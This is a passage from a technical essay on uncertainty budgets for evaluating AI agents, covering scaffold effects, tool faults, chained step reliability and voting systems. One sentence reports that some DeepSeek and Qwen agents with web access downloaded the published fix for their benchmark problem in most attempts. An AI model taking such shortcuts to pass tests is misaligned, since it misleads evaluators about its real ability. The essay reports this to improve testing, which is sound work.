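A correction, even one from the right model, helps only if the two scaffolds seldom disagree about a case. Suppose the developer's test of 2,000 cases found a failure rate of 4 per cent. The shop then runs 500 new cases in both scaffolds, and 20 of them fail only in its own scaffold while 10 fail only in the developer's. The correction is 2 points, with an uncertainty of 1.1 points, and the corrected rate of 6 per cent has an uncertainty of 1.2 points. The 500 cases in the shop's own scaffold would alone have given an uncertainty of about 1.1 points, so the correction was not worth making.

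The variation between scaffolds belongs in the budget when the buyer has not yet chosen one, or when the supplier will change it during the period. Such changes are common. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a finding that popular coding scaffolds put out more than two releases a day, but it also cites a result that found no significant gain in score over 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold.

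Let σ be the standard deviation of the model's failure rate across the scaffolds the buyer might get. If the test averages over H of these scaffolds, the uncertainty about one future scaffold is σ√(1 + 1/H). This is 1.41σ with one tested scaffold and approaches σ with many, but it can't go below σ because nobody knows which scaffold the buyer will get.

### Separating the scaffold from the model and from noise

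To find out how much scaffolds matter, a tester can cross models with scaffolds, as the pilot for judges and prompts did, and repeat each pairing on the same tasks. This invented example has two models, two scaffolds and two runs of each pairing:

| | Scores in scaffold 1 | Scores in scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70%, 72% | 75%, 77% |
| Model B | 64%, 66% | 61%, 63% |

The overall mean is 68.5 per cent. Model A averages 73.5 and model B 63.5, so the model effects are +5 and −5 points. The scaffolds average 68 and 69, so their effects are only −0.5 and +0.5. Adding these effects to the overall mean gives 73 per cent for model A in scaffold 1, but it averaged 71. The 2-point difference is the interaction between the model and the scaffold. The noise is the 1-point difference between each run and its pairing's average.

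Moving from scaffold 1 to scaffold 2 raises model A's score by 5 points and lowers model B's by 3, though the two scaffolds are almost equal on average. A buyer with one model therefore needs to count the interaction between model and scaffold as well as the scaffold's average effect.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split the variation in scores into the same four parts. They square each part and add it up over all the runs. They then define the harness share as

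(SS_H + SS_MH)/SS_T

where SS_H is the sum of squares for the scaffold, SS_MH is the one for the interaction and SS_T is the total. In the invented example, the sums are 200 for the model, 2 for the scaffold, 32 for the interaction and 8 for noise, so the harness share is 34/242, or 14 per cent.

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58 per cent of the variance, the scaffold for 12, the interaction between the two for 12 and run-to-run variation for 18. The scaffold and the interaction together therefore accounted for 24 per cent of the variance, a share that reached 40 per cent on tasks that require finding a fact in a long patient history.

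These harness shares are probably somewhat too high. Each pairing's average comes from only three runs, so the averages would differ a little even if all the scaffolds were equivalent. In a grid of this size, noise alone should produce a harness share of about 0.4 times the run-to-run share. That would explain roughly 7 of the 24 percentage points. On the clinical data workflows, where run-to-run variation made up 40 per cent of the variance, it would explain about 16 of 24 points.

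A budget needs σ in percentage points, so a share of variance can't be entered directly. The tester can estimate σ² for one model by subtracting the run-to-run variance, divided by the number of runs per scaffold, from the variance between the model's scaffold averages. In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-OSS-120B scored between 36 and 80 per cent on the patient histories, depending on the scaffold, which gives a σ of about 17 points. On clinical calculations, it scored between 12 and 16 per cent in the same five scaffolds, which gives a σ of under 2 points.

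### Why published differences disagree

Some researchers report large effects from scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected cases in which the same model was run in different scaffolds. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of the problems in one scaffold and 34 per cent in another, and o4-mini's two results differed by nearly 48 points. They also ran their own experiment on 100 problems from the same benchmark. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, compared seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data and updating repositories.

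Other studies find much less uncertainty from scaffold and tools. Liu and Han ran three widely used coding scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, including a pool of 445 problems, which is enough to detect fairly small differences. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours.

| Tasks | Models × scaffolds | Runs of each pairing | Difference between scaffolds with the model fixed |
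|---|---|---|---|
| 100 software problems | 3 × 3 | 2 | 8.5 to 13 points between best and worst |
| 274 general work tasks | 10 × 7 | 1 | 5.0 to 9.5 points between best and worst for nine models, 39.2 for the tenth |
| 445 software problems | 4 × 3 | 1 or 2 | Within 5 points in 8 of 12 comparisons |
| 36 research tasks | 3 × 3 | 3 | At most 0.035 in the best of three runs and 0.055 in the average, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

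Noise explains part of the disagreement. Even when several scaffolds are equally good, noise creates a gap between the best and worst scores, and this gap tends to grow with the number of scaffolds. If single runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in some of the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, seven identical scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points on average. That is a large part of the 5.0 to 9.5 point gaps that Yao and colleagues found for most models using single runs.

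Liu and Han checked for this by running the same model in the same scaffold again. On the 45 hardest problems, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13 per cent of problems at the median, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26 per cent. In one run on the larger pool, one scaffold scored 3.4 points lower than another, a statistically significant difference. Over two runs the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

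Small samples make such mistakes more likely. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 problems detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 problems detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. But neither noise nor small samples can plausibly explain gaps of 34 or 39 points.

Many of the very large gaps seem to come from poor connections between the model, scaffold and benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one. The 39-point gap in *Harness-Bench* was for a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, which did badly in a scaffold called Goose. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, the model tried 69 times to call tools that Goose doesn't have, usually a tool for reading files. Other models read the files through Goose's command line.

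The same model also had the largest gap on Liu and Han's 445 problems, where it scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' medical tasks, the share of attempts that ended with a usable answer differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds, but scores on questions that every scaffold answered usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

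The measured effect of scaffolds also depends on which ones are compared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance as models in their experiment. But they built the three scaffolds to differ, from a minimal one that could not retry after an error to a full one that checked its work and could return to an earlier state. They also picked three models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, which kept the variance between models small. Their result shows that a poor scaffold can hold back a good model, but it gives little idea of how much a buyer would gain by switching from one well-developed product to another.

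Task type probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. A scaffold matters more when the history is too long for the model to read at once. With input tightly limited, Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the part of their scaffold that summarises old steps. One model's success rate on browser tasks fell by 39 points, but its score on clinical calculations hardly changed.

The way a score is calculated can also hide a difference. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.035 compares the best of three runs, so it is of little use for predicting what a user who gets one attempt will see. Yao and colleagues gave partial credit for incomplete work. GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores in the seven scaffolds had a standard deviation of only 1.9 points, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9 points. The 9-point variation is more relevant to the shop, which counts a case as a failure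 if any part of it is wrong.

I read the evidence as showing that the choice of scaffold changes the score by a few points for most pairings of a capable model with a mature scaffold, and occasionally by tens of points. A standard deviation describes such a distribution badly, so it is better to look for the severe failures directly, by checking a pilot for calls to missing tools, responses that were cut short and attempts with no answer. If the pilot finds none, the buyer might treat the remaining difference as lying within plus or minus 5 points. With a uniform distribution, that gives a standard uncertainty of 5/√3, or 2.9 points. This figure is rough, since it comes from software tasks with much higher failure rates than the shop's. Even so, it is well above the shop's target of at most 0.79 points for all sources together, so the shop should fix the scaffold in its contract rather than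 budget for an unknown one.

### When the scaffold does the model's work

A test can also give nearly the same score to every model because the scaffold makes the decisions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports this for ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent collects trade records from a simulated service. The service sometimes fails or returns duplicates, so the agent has to retry, remove the duplicates and submit a clean set. Two frontier models each averaged 97.5 out of 100 on the published leaderboard, and a simple program with no language model scored 96.8.

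The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the models had almost nothing left to decide. The scoring was also faulty, because it checked the form of the submission and the agent's own report but never compared the records with the correct ones. An invented set of records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty file scored 0.648.

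Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then changed the scaffold and the scoring separately, using seven models and five runs of one task:

| Who makes the decisions | Scored on form | Scored against the correct records |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | All models 0.987 | All models 1.000 |
| Model | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

With the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical files, so better scoring could not separate them. When the scaffold was changed to let the models make the decisions but the scoring stayed the same, Llama-3.3-70B received 0.523 for submissions that contained nothing correct. The scores reflected what the models had done only when both the scaffold and the scoring were changed. Even then, some of the zeros are little evidence of how well a model handles a faulty service, because the weakest models failed to submit usable files.

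Zhang, Motaali and colleagues suggest either giving the decisions back to the model or describing the score as the performance of the whole system. The second option suits the shop because it will deploy the scaffold along with the model. But the shop should not use such a score to choose between models for a different scaffold. Relabeling the score also does not fix scoring that accepts invented records. Before trusting its own test, the shop could run the test on a simple program without a model, and then submit an empty result and an invented one.

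### Faults in the tools

The shop's assistant depends on an order lookup and a payment tool, which may work during a test and fail in use. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how twelve models handle such failures by putting faults into the tools for 1,106 tasks. Each task still had at least one route to the right answer, such as retrying a call or checking another source. The averages below are over all twelve models.

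| Fault | What it might look like in the shop | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | The lookup renames the field for the order total | 42% |
| Call garbled on the way | The order number gets lost before it reaches the lookup | 26% |
| Outage or crash | The lookup times out | 33% |
| Altered form of the result | The amount arrives as text inside a longer record | 58% |
| Conflicting sources | The order system and the payment system show different amounts | 32% |

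Different tasks received different faults, so part of the variation between rows may come from the tasks. The best model solved 51 per cent of all the tasks. On a subset of 200 tasks, five models scored roughly 35 to 50 points lower than they did on the same tasks with working tools. After a failure, a short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised success by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while ten extra rounds without a hint added only 3.5 to 11.5. The models therefore seem to have had more trouble recognising the faults than working around them. Newer models may do better.

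Those rates apply when a fault has already occurred, so the shop also needs to know how often faults occur. If a share q of cases meets a fault, and the assistant fails on a fraction f₀ of cases with working tools and f₁ of cases with a fault, the formula for a mix of cases gives

F = (1 − q)f₀ + q f₁

Suppose f₀ is 4 per cent, f₁ is 45 per cent and q is 1 per cent. The failure rate F is then 4.4 per cent. The sensitivity coefficient for q is f₁ − f₀, or 0.41. If the shop knows only that q lies between 0 and 2 per cent, the standard uncertainty of q is 1/√3 = 0.58 points, which contributes 0.24 points to the uncertainty of F. The coefficient for f₁ is q, or 0.01. If the shop estimates f₁ from 100 cases with deliberate faults, its uncertainty of 5 points contributes 0.05 points. A modest fault test is therefore enough, and the shop would reduce the uncertainty of F more by estimating q from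 a year of the lookup's error logs.

Outages also come in clusters. If the lookup fails for one day between January and March, the outage would affect about 1.1 per cent of the quarter's cases, assuming an even flow, and raise the failure rate by nearly half a percentage point. A test on an ordinary afternoon would not show this. Error logs can also miss cases where a tool returns a plausible but wrong amount, since no error occurs. To estimate how often that happens, the shop has to compare a sample of the lookup's answers with the original orders.

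A tool can also raise a test score by giving agents access to a published fix, which a customer's new software problem won't have. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the problem they were supposed to solve in 71 per cent of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the connection.

### Time, memory and other limits

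An attempt may also fail because it reaches a limit on time, memory or output. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, one scaffold running a particular model reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. A longer limit might have changed those results with the same model.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line, changed its time and resource limits in version 4.0 so that they would no longer affect scores. Its maintainers chose the new limits after running the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they expected agents to need. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours. Version 4.0 had fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and the newest models rarely or never ran out of time, though Sonnet 5 sometimes did. The maintainers also removed or repaired some tasks, so the new limits may not account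 for all of the improvement. They now treat any change in an agent's resources as a new major version, which requires everyone to run their tests again.

Generous limits make sense for comparing models, because they remove variation that has little to do with ability. But if the shop will stop the assistant after five minutes per case, it should test with that limit and count the cases that run out of time as failures. If it expects slower servers after Christmas, it should also run some cases at those slower speeds, because the assistant may complete fewer of them in time.

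Failures of the test equipment are different because they aren't evidence about the assistant. The evaluator can try to rerun the affected cases, but this may not always work. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70 per cent of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 per cent. The evaluator can use a narrower range only with evidence that the missing problems are no harder or easier than the rest.

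## Combining uncertainty across a chain of steps

The tests so far have treated the shop's assistant as a single unit, but it handles a refund case in a series of steps, such as reading the email, looking up the order, applying the policy and paying the customer. If a supplier has already tested each step, the shop can calculate the whole assistant's failure rate from those results only if it knows how the steps combine and whether they tend to fail on the same cases. The supplier must also have tested each step on the kind of input that the earlier steps will pass to it.

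### When every step has to succeed

In the simplest system, a case succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the system never retries a step. If step i succeeds with probability rᵢ regardless of what happened in the other steps, the reliability of a chain of n steps is

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses this formula to argue that small error rates compound across steps. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete 90.4 per cent of 10-step tasks but only 36.6 per cent of 100-step tasks. This calculation treats the 99 per cent as exact, but a success rate measured by testing always has some uncertainty.

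To include the uncertainty, the shop needs the sensitivity coefficient of each step. Differentiating the product with respect to rᵢ removes that factor, so the coefficient is R/rᵢ. Take 20 steps, each with a reliability of 0.99 and a standard uncertainty of 0.005, about what 400 tests of each step would give. Then R is 0.99²⁰ = 0.818, each coefficient is 0.818/0.99 = 0.826, and each step contributes 0.826 × 0.005 = 0.0041.

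If the errors in the 20 estimates are independent, the contributions combine as a root sum of squares, and the uncertainty of R is √20 × 0.0041 = 0.018. If all 20 estimates share the same error, the contributions add directly, to 20 × 0.0041 = 0.083. The general combination law also covers the cases in between. Suppose the buyer needs a reliability of at least 75 per cent:

| Correlation between the errors in any two step estimates | Uncertainty of R (points) | Probability that R is at least 75% |
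|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 87% |
| 1 | 8.3 | 79% |

The tests of the individual steps are equally precise in every row. A buyer who wants 95 per cent confidence would accept the system in the first two rows and reject it in the last two. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the uncertainty by 70 per cent, because 20 steps form 190 pairs and each pair adds a little uncertainty.

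Shared errors usually come from how the tests are run. One judge may have graded every step, or all the test inputs may have been easier than real ones. Suppose the uncertainty of 0.005 combines 0.004 from sampling, which is independent for each step, and 0.003 from the strictness of a single judge. Sampling matters more for one step, but over 20 steps the sampling errors partly cancel and contribute 1.5 points, while the judge's error adds up to 5.0 points. As with the reference resistor, it is clearest to give the judge its own line in the budget.

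### Steps that fail on the same cases

The correlation in that table is between errors in the estimates, and it changes the uncertainty of R. The outcomes of the steps can also be correlated, because a confusing email may cause trouble for several of them. This changes R itself. For two steps, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the probability that both succeed as

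r₁r₂ + ρ√(r₁(1 − r₁)r₂(1 − r₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, both succeed in 81 per cent of cases when ρ is 0 and in 85.5 per cent when ρ is 0.5. Positive correlation helps here because the failures fall on the same cases and leave more of the others untouched.

The step reliabilities alone therefore leave R uncertain. With 20 steps at 99 per cent, R could range from 80 per cent, if no two steps fail on the same case, to 99 per cent, if they all fail on the same cases. The product, 81.8 per cent, is near the bottom of that range. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out value-added tax, notes that real accuracy can be higher than the product when errors cluster on hard cases, and lower when errors are spread out or when handing work from one agent to another causes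 new errors.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would imply, and concludes that positive correlation between errors makes long tasks much less reliable. But in the formula above, positive correlation raises the chance of complete success if the step reliabilities stay the same. The paper's own expression for the failure probability also grows without limit as tasks get longer, although a probability cannot exceed 1. A more plausible explanation is that later steps are less reliable than earlier ones. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, also finds that long tasks go wrong faster than a constant error rate predicts, and suggests this happens because most agents are poor at noticing and undoing early mistakes.

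Multiplication is exact, even when steps are correlated, if each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. Testers can easily use each step's overall success rate instead. Suppose each of three steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time when all earlier steps succeeded, and never succeeds after a mistake. The chain succeeds 0.9³ = 72.9 per cent of the time. Across complete runs, however, the steps have overall success rates of 90, 81 and 72.9 per cent. Multiplying those rates gives 53 per cent, because it counts early mistakes again at every later step.

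Lin and colleagues found that the product of the step rates understated the reliability of all but the shortest runs on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents carry out tasks through text commands. This held for both models they tested. On chains of questions, they found a weak correlation in only one of four conditions, the one in which the model's chains of reasoning shared a context. The effect is probably stronger when later steps act on the results of earlier ones.

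### Measuring how mistakes spread

A tester can measure how much damage early mistakes do by running the same step with a correct history and with the agent's own history. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, did this with five open-weight models and chains of one to eight tool calls. Each tool took a number and returned another, and the model had to choose the next tool based on whether the returned number was odd or even. A call counted as correct only if the model chose the right tool and gave it the right number. The researchers either supplied a correct history before every call or had the model continue from whatever it had done so far.

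The results for the model with the most data, Llama-3.1-8B, were as follows:

| Calls in the chain | Correct with a clean history | Correct with the model's own history | Share of clean performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 39.1% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 68.0% |

The decline in the clean column shows the effect of a longer history, and the gap between the two columns shows the effect of the model's own mistakes. The other small model, allam-2-7b, also lost 68 per cent at six calls. However, it tended to apply the odd-or-even rule backwards, so it was hardly doing the task. The three larger models made few mistakes. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B, made none in 298 calls with its own history, so these tasks were too easy to show how its mistakes would spread.

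These results also allow a rough check of the product formula. If Llama-3.1-8B had a 57.2 per cent chance of getting each call right when it had made no earlier mistakes, and got every call after a mistake wrong, it would get an average of 21.5 per cent of the calls in a six-call chain right. The measured figure was 17.9 per cent, but there were only 65 such chains, so the difference could be due to chance.

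The formula works here partly because the scoring made recovery impossible. After a mistake, the model had the wrong number, and the correct one depended on constants inside the tools that were never shown to it. None of the 869 calls that followed a mistake matched the answer key. Noorain and colleagues point out that under this rule, a model that often corrects itself would get the same score as one that never does. They still fitted a statistical model to estimate how severely a mistake affects later calls. The scoring rule had already fixed this value at exactly 1 for both language models, but the estimates were 0.92 and 0.73, with narrow intervals and no warning signs.

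They then rescored the stored answers and gave credit for any call that continued correctly from the number the model had, even if that number was wrong. On this measure, a previous mistake made the next call about 15 per cent less likely to be right for Llama-3.1-8B and 32 per cent less likely for allam-2-7b, with wide intervals around both figures. Most of the apparent damage therefore came from working correctly on a wrong number. The new score helps identify what to fix, but a model can do well on it and still fail the task, because the shop's measurand depends on the customer receiving the right amount.

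Real tasks often allow some recovery. If the assistant looks up the wrong order, it may notice that the customer's name doesn't match. Some mistakes are harder to reverse, especially those in a plan that all the later steps follow. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that the vast majority of unrecoverable failures began with a flawed plan in the first step. With GPT-4o as the planner, the share of cases with such an error ranged from 11 per cent on one benchmark to 40 per cent on another. The models are old now, but the finding shows why the shop should not assume that errors matter equally at every step.

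### Where the linear law fails

The combination law's linear approximation works well for short chains whose step reliabilities are known precisely, but less well for long chains and for systems that branch or retry.

For a chain of 100 steps, each with a success rate of 0.99, R is 36.6 per cent. If all the steps share a standard uncertainty of 0.005, the linear law gives R a standard uncertainty of 18.5 percentage points. An interval of two standard uncertainties on either side of R runs from slightly below zero, which is impossible for a success rate, to 74 per cent.

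The linear law can understate the uncertainty when a chain branches. Suppose a share b of cases goes down branch A and the rest down branch B, so that R = bR_A + (1 − b)R_B. The sensitivity coefficient of b is R_A − R_B. If tests put both branches at 95 per cent, that coefficient is zero, and the linear law leaves out the uncertainty in b. But if each estimate has an independent uncertainty of 3 points, the branches may well differ, in which case b affects R. If b is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the full uncertainty is 2.4 points, while the linear law gives 2.1.

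Retries change the formula, because a step can fail without the whole case failing. Suppose a step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the scaffold detects a share d of its failures and retries them once, with the same chance of success as the first attempt. The step's reliability becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × d × 0.9. Over ten steps, the chain succeeds 35 per cent of the time if the scaffold detects no failures, 57 per cent if it detects half and 90 per cent if it detects them all. The result depends heavily on d, which tests of the step do not measure. Giving the retry the same chance of success is optimistic, because a failure often indicates a hard case.

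If the scaffold detects every failure, the chance that a step with success rate r fails twice is (1 − r)². The slope of this curve is zero at r = 1, so if a step passed all its tests and someone entered r = 1 for it, the step would add nothing to the uncertainty budget, however few tests there were.

JCGM's Supplement 1 to the GUM illustrates this kind of problem with the calibration of a microwave power meter, where the result is the sum of the squares of two quantities, both estimated as zero. The linear law gives an uncertainty of exactly zero. Including the next terms in the expansion gives the correct standard uncertainty, but the resulting 95 per cent interval, from −98 to +98 millionths, includes negative values, which are impossible for a sum of squares.

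### Monte Carlo propagation

The supplement offers the Monte Carlo method, which replaces the straight-line approximation with repeated random draws. The analyst assigns a probability distribution to each input, draws one value from each distribution, and calculates the result. After perhaps a million repetitions, the average of the results is the estimate, their standard deviation is the standard uncertainty, and the middle 95 per cent of the sorted results gives a 95 per cent interval. For the power meter, the shortest interval containing 95 per cent of the results runs from 0 to 150 millionths.

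The method needs no sensitivity coefficients, so the analyst can write branches and retries into a program. Shared errors are also easy to include. If one judge graded every step, the program draws the judge's error once per repetition and applies it to all the steps. For the chain of 100 steps, using a beta distribution for the shared step reliability, the 95 per cent interval is about 11 to 76 per cent and contains no impossible values. For the chain of 20 steps, the method gives 64 to 95 per cent and the linear law gives 65 to 98 per cent, so the linear approximation is much better for the shorter chain.

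JCGM recommends running both methods when in doubt. If the ends of the two intervals agree to the number of digits that matter, the analyst can use the linear law for that problem and for sufficiently similar ones later. In an example from the calibration of weights, the Monte Carlo uncertainty is 40 per cent larger than the linear law's, because the linear law gives zero weight to the air density and the densities of the weights, much as it did to the share b.

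A simulation cannot show how steps depend on each other, though. If the program draws step outcomes independently when they are correlated, even a million repetitions will give a precise but wrong answer. When an engineer cannot estimate a correlation, JCGM suggests repeating the calculation with several trial values to see how much the result changes. The shop could do the same, and spend money on measuring the correlation only if the decision depends on it.

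### Interval methods and HIP-LLM

Monte Carlo propagation needs a distribution for every input, even when nobody has a good reason to choose one. Interval methods need only a lower and upper limit for each input. The range of 80 to 99 per cent for the chain of 20 steps is an example, since it assumes nothing about how the failures are related. Such ranges are safe but often too wide to support a decision.

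Imprecise probability uses a set of prior distributions instead of a single one. Suppose a component fails 3 of 10 tests, and the analyst considers every beta prior whose two parameters are between 1 and 3. After updating on the tests, the mean estimate of the failure rate ranges from 29 to 43 per cent. This range, often called an envelope, shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior.

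*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a method called HIP-LLM. The method divides a model's work into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. It treats the success rates of subdomains in the same domain as draws from a common distribution, so the estimate for a subdomain with few tests also uses results from the others. It then weights the subdomains by the operational profile and repeats the calculation for many priors.

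They also calculate the probability that the next n tasks will all succeed. Every step in this chain has the same unknown success rate, so all the steps share the same error in the estimate of that rate.

In their experiments, the choice of weights mattered more for some models than for others. Raising the weight of the harder of two reading benchmarks from 10 to 90 per cent reduced GPT-4o's average from 87 to 59 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from 89 to 85 per cent.

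HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent and that the model starts each one without memory of the others. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents whose tasks depend on each other through memory or tools. Anyone using the method for a system of several agents therefore has to add a description of how the agents' failures combine.

### Predicting a voting system from its agents

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) add that description in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, a study of a system that finds a chemical's official hazard statements on the European Chemicals Agency's website. One agent finds the page, another turns it into images and a third reads the hazard codes from the images. The researchers asked whether it would help to replace the third agent with three agents, built on different models, that vote on each code.

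Three agents each read saved pages for nine substances ten times. Three of the 270 calls were lost to server errors. An answer counted as correct only if its whole set of codes matched the official record. No agent failed on the two substances with a single code. On the seven with several codes, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. The researchers assumed that 80 per cent of demands would concern substances with several codes.

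They used HIP-LLM to turn each agent's results into a range of failure probabilities, and then calculated the failure probability of the voting system as

θ_sys = θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ

Here θ_V is the probability that the voting rule fails, perhaps because of a software fault, and Φ is the probability that at least two agents fail. Under this formula, adding agents can never reduce the system's failure probability below θ_V.

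If the agents fail independently with probabilities a, b and c, then Φ = ab + ac + bc − 2abc. For substances with several codes, the lower ends of the ranges are 0.0003, 0.102 and 0.423. The product of the last two is 0.043 and the other terms are tiny, so nearly all the predicted failures come from the two weaker agents outvoting the best one. With θ_V set to 0.001, the failure probability is 0.044 at the lower ends of the ranges and 0.069 at the upper ends. The overall prediction is a weighted average of these figures and those for single-code substances.

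| System | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05 to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2 to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9 to 37.7% |
| Voting, predicted from the separate agents | 3.6 to 6.2% |
| Voting, from the observed votes | 1.2 to 5.0% |

The predicted and measured ranges overlap, and the prediction is somewhat pessimistic. Tunctürk and colleagues call this a consistency check because the observed votes came from the same runs as the agents' individual results. A real prediction would have to be tested on new substances.

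To allow for common causes, such as a prompt that misleads all three agents, the calculation assumes that a fraction γ of the best agent's failures is shared by all three and that the remaining failures are independent. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increases the upper end of the prediction only from 6.2 to 7.2 per cent. Raising θ_V to 5 per cent has a much larger effect, moving the predicted range to 8.3 to 10.8 per cent and removing most of the advantage over Gemini-2.5-Flash alone.

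The small effect of γ offers limited reassurance, because γ cannot represent the main risk, which is a weakness shared by the two worse agents. It applies to the best agent's failures, and the best agent hardly ever fails. At the lower ends of their ranges, the two worse agents would both fail on 4.3 per cent of substances with several codes if their failures were independent. With the same individual failure rates but without independence, they could both fail on anywhere from 0 to 10.2 per cent.

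If Gemini's and Qwen's failures in the experiment were independent, we would expect both to fail in about three runs, but there were no such runs. This is weak evidence against independence, because all of Gemini's failures were on one substance and Qwen's were on three others. With seven substances, there was a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap even if their failures were unrelated.

The clustering also makes the ranges in the table too narrow, because the calculation treats ten runs on the same substance as ten independent demands. When the researchers counted each substance once, the prediction widened to between 4.8 and 40.7 per cent, and the data were no longer enough to distinguish voting from the best single agent. Even these wider ranges show only how the average estimate changes with the prior, and leave out the sampling uncertainty around each estimate. The researchers also chose the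 nine substances for convenience, and the models may have known some of the classifications from training.

The vote failed only once, in a situation that the formula leaves out. Gemini's call was lost to a server error, so the two remaining agents had to agree, and one of them omitted a code. The vote corrected the other 36 cases in which a single agent failed. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that designers should compare a voting system with the best single agent, not the average one, and should test the voting rule as carefully as the agents, including when an agent is unavailable.

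### Composing results or testing end to end

Testing each step separately does not usually reduce the number of test cases needed initially. Suppose the shop's assistant has four independent steps, each 99 per cent reliable, so it fails on 3.9 per cent of cases. Testing each step on 2,300 inputs gives an uncertainty of about 0.4 percentage points for the whole chain. Running 2,300 complete cases gives about the same uncertainty and executes the same total number of steps. The complete cases also include the effects of retries, handovers and correlated failures, so the shop doesn't have to model them.

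Combining the error rates of individual steps is most attractive when failures of the whole chain are too rare to observe directly. If two independent checks each miss 1 per cent of dangerous errors, both miss the same error 0.01 per cent of the time. Showing directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than this would require testing about 30,000 dangerous errors, with none missed by both checks. But if the two checks' misses have a correlation of just 0.1, the combined miss rate is 0.11 per cent, 11 times as high. Any claim about the combined rate depends almost entirely on evidence about the correlation, which has to come from running both checks on the same cases.

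The other advantage of composition is that it reduces retesting when something changes. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation whenever a model version, a prompt or the mix of demands changes, and using the result to decide whether to release the new version. A new mix of demands is the easiest change to handle, because the old test results only need new weights. A new component needs its own tests. If the shop replaces the order lookup, it might run 2,300 lookups instead of 2,300 complete cases, which saves a lot of work if a person has to grade each case.

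That saving depends on the other steps receiving the same kind of input as before. If the new lookup returns the order total in a different format, the old tests of the policy step no longer apply, and the shop has to repeat them. A small end-to-end test is a useful check, but with 500 complete cases its uncertainty is about 0.9 points, so it would probably miss a half-point error in the composed figure. Checking that figure to within 0.4 points takes as many complete cases as measuring the failure rate directly.

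An end-to-end test is therefore the better basis for the shop's decision, and tests of single steps mainly help find what to fix. This is especially true because one model probably performs most of the steps, so when the supplier updates it, nearly every component changes at once and the shop has to repeat most of the tests whichever method it uses.

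## Carrying the result from the test to actual use

Even a complete end-to-end test measures the assistant only under test conditions. Between January and March, the mix of cases may be different, customers will react to what the assistant tells them, staff may have less time to check its work, and a supplier may update the model or the order lookup. As with a difference in scaffold, the shop should correct the result for known differences and enter the remaining uncertainty in the budget.

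### Correcting for a different mix of demands

The earlier formula for a mix of cases also applies here. With pₖ for the share of kind k in use and θₖ for the failure rate on that kind, it is

θ = Σ pₖ θₖ

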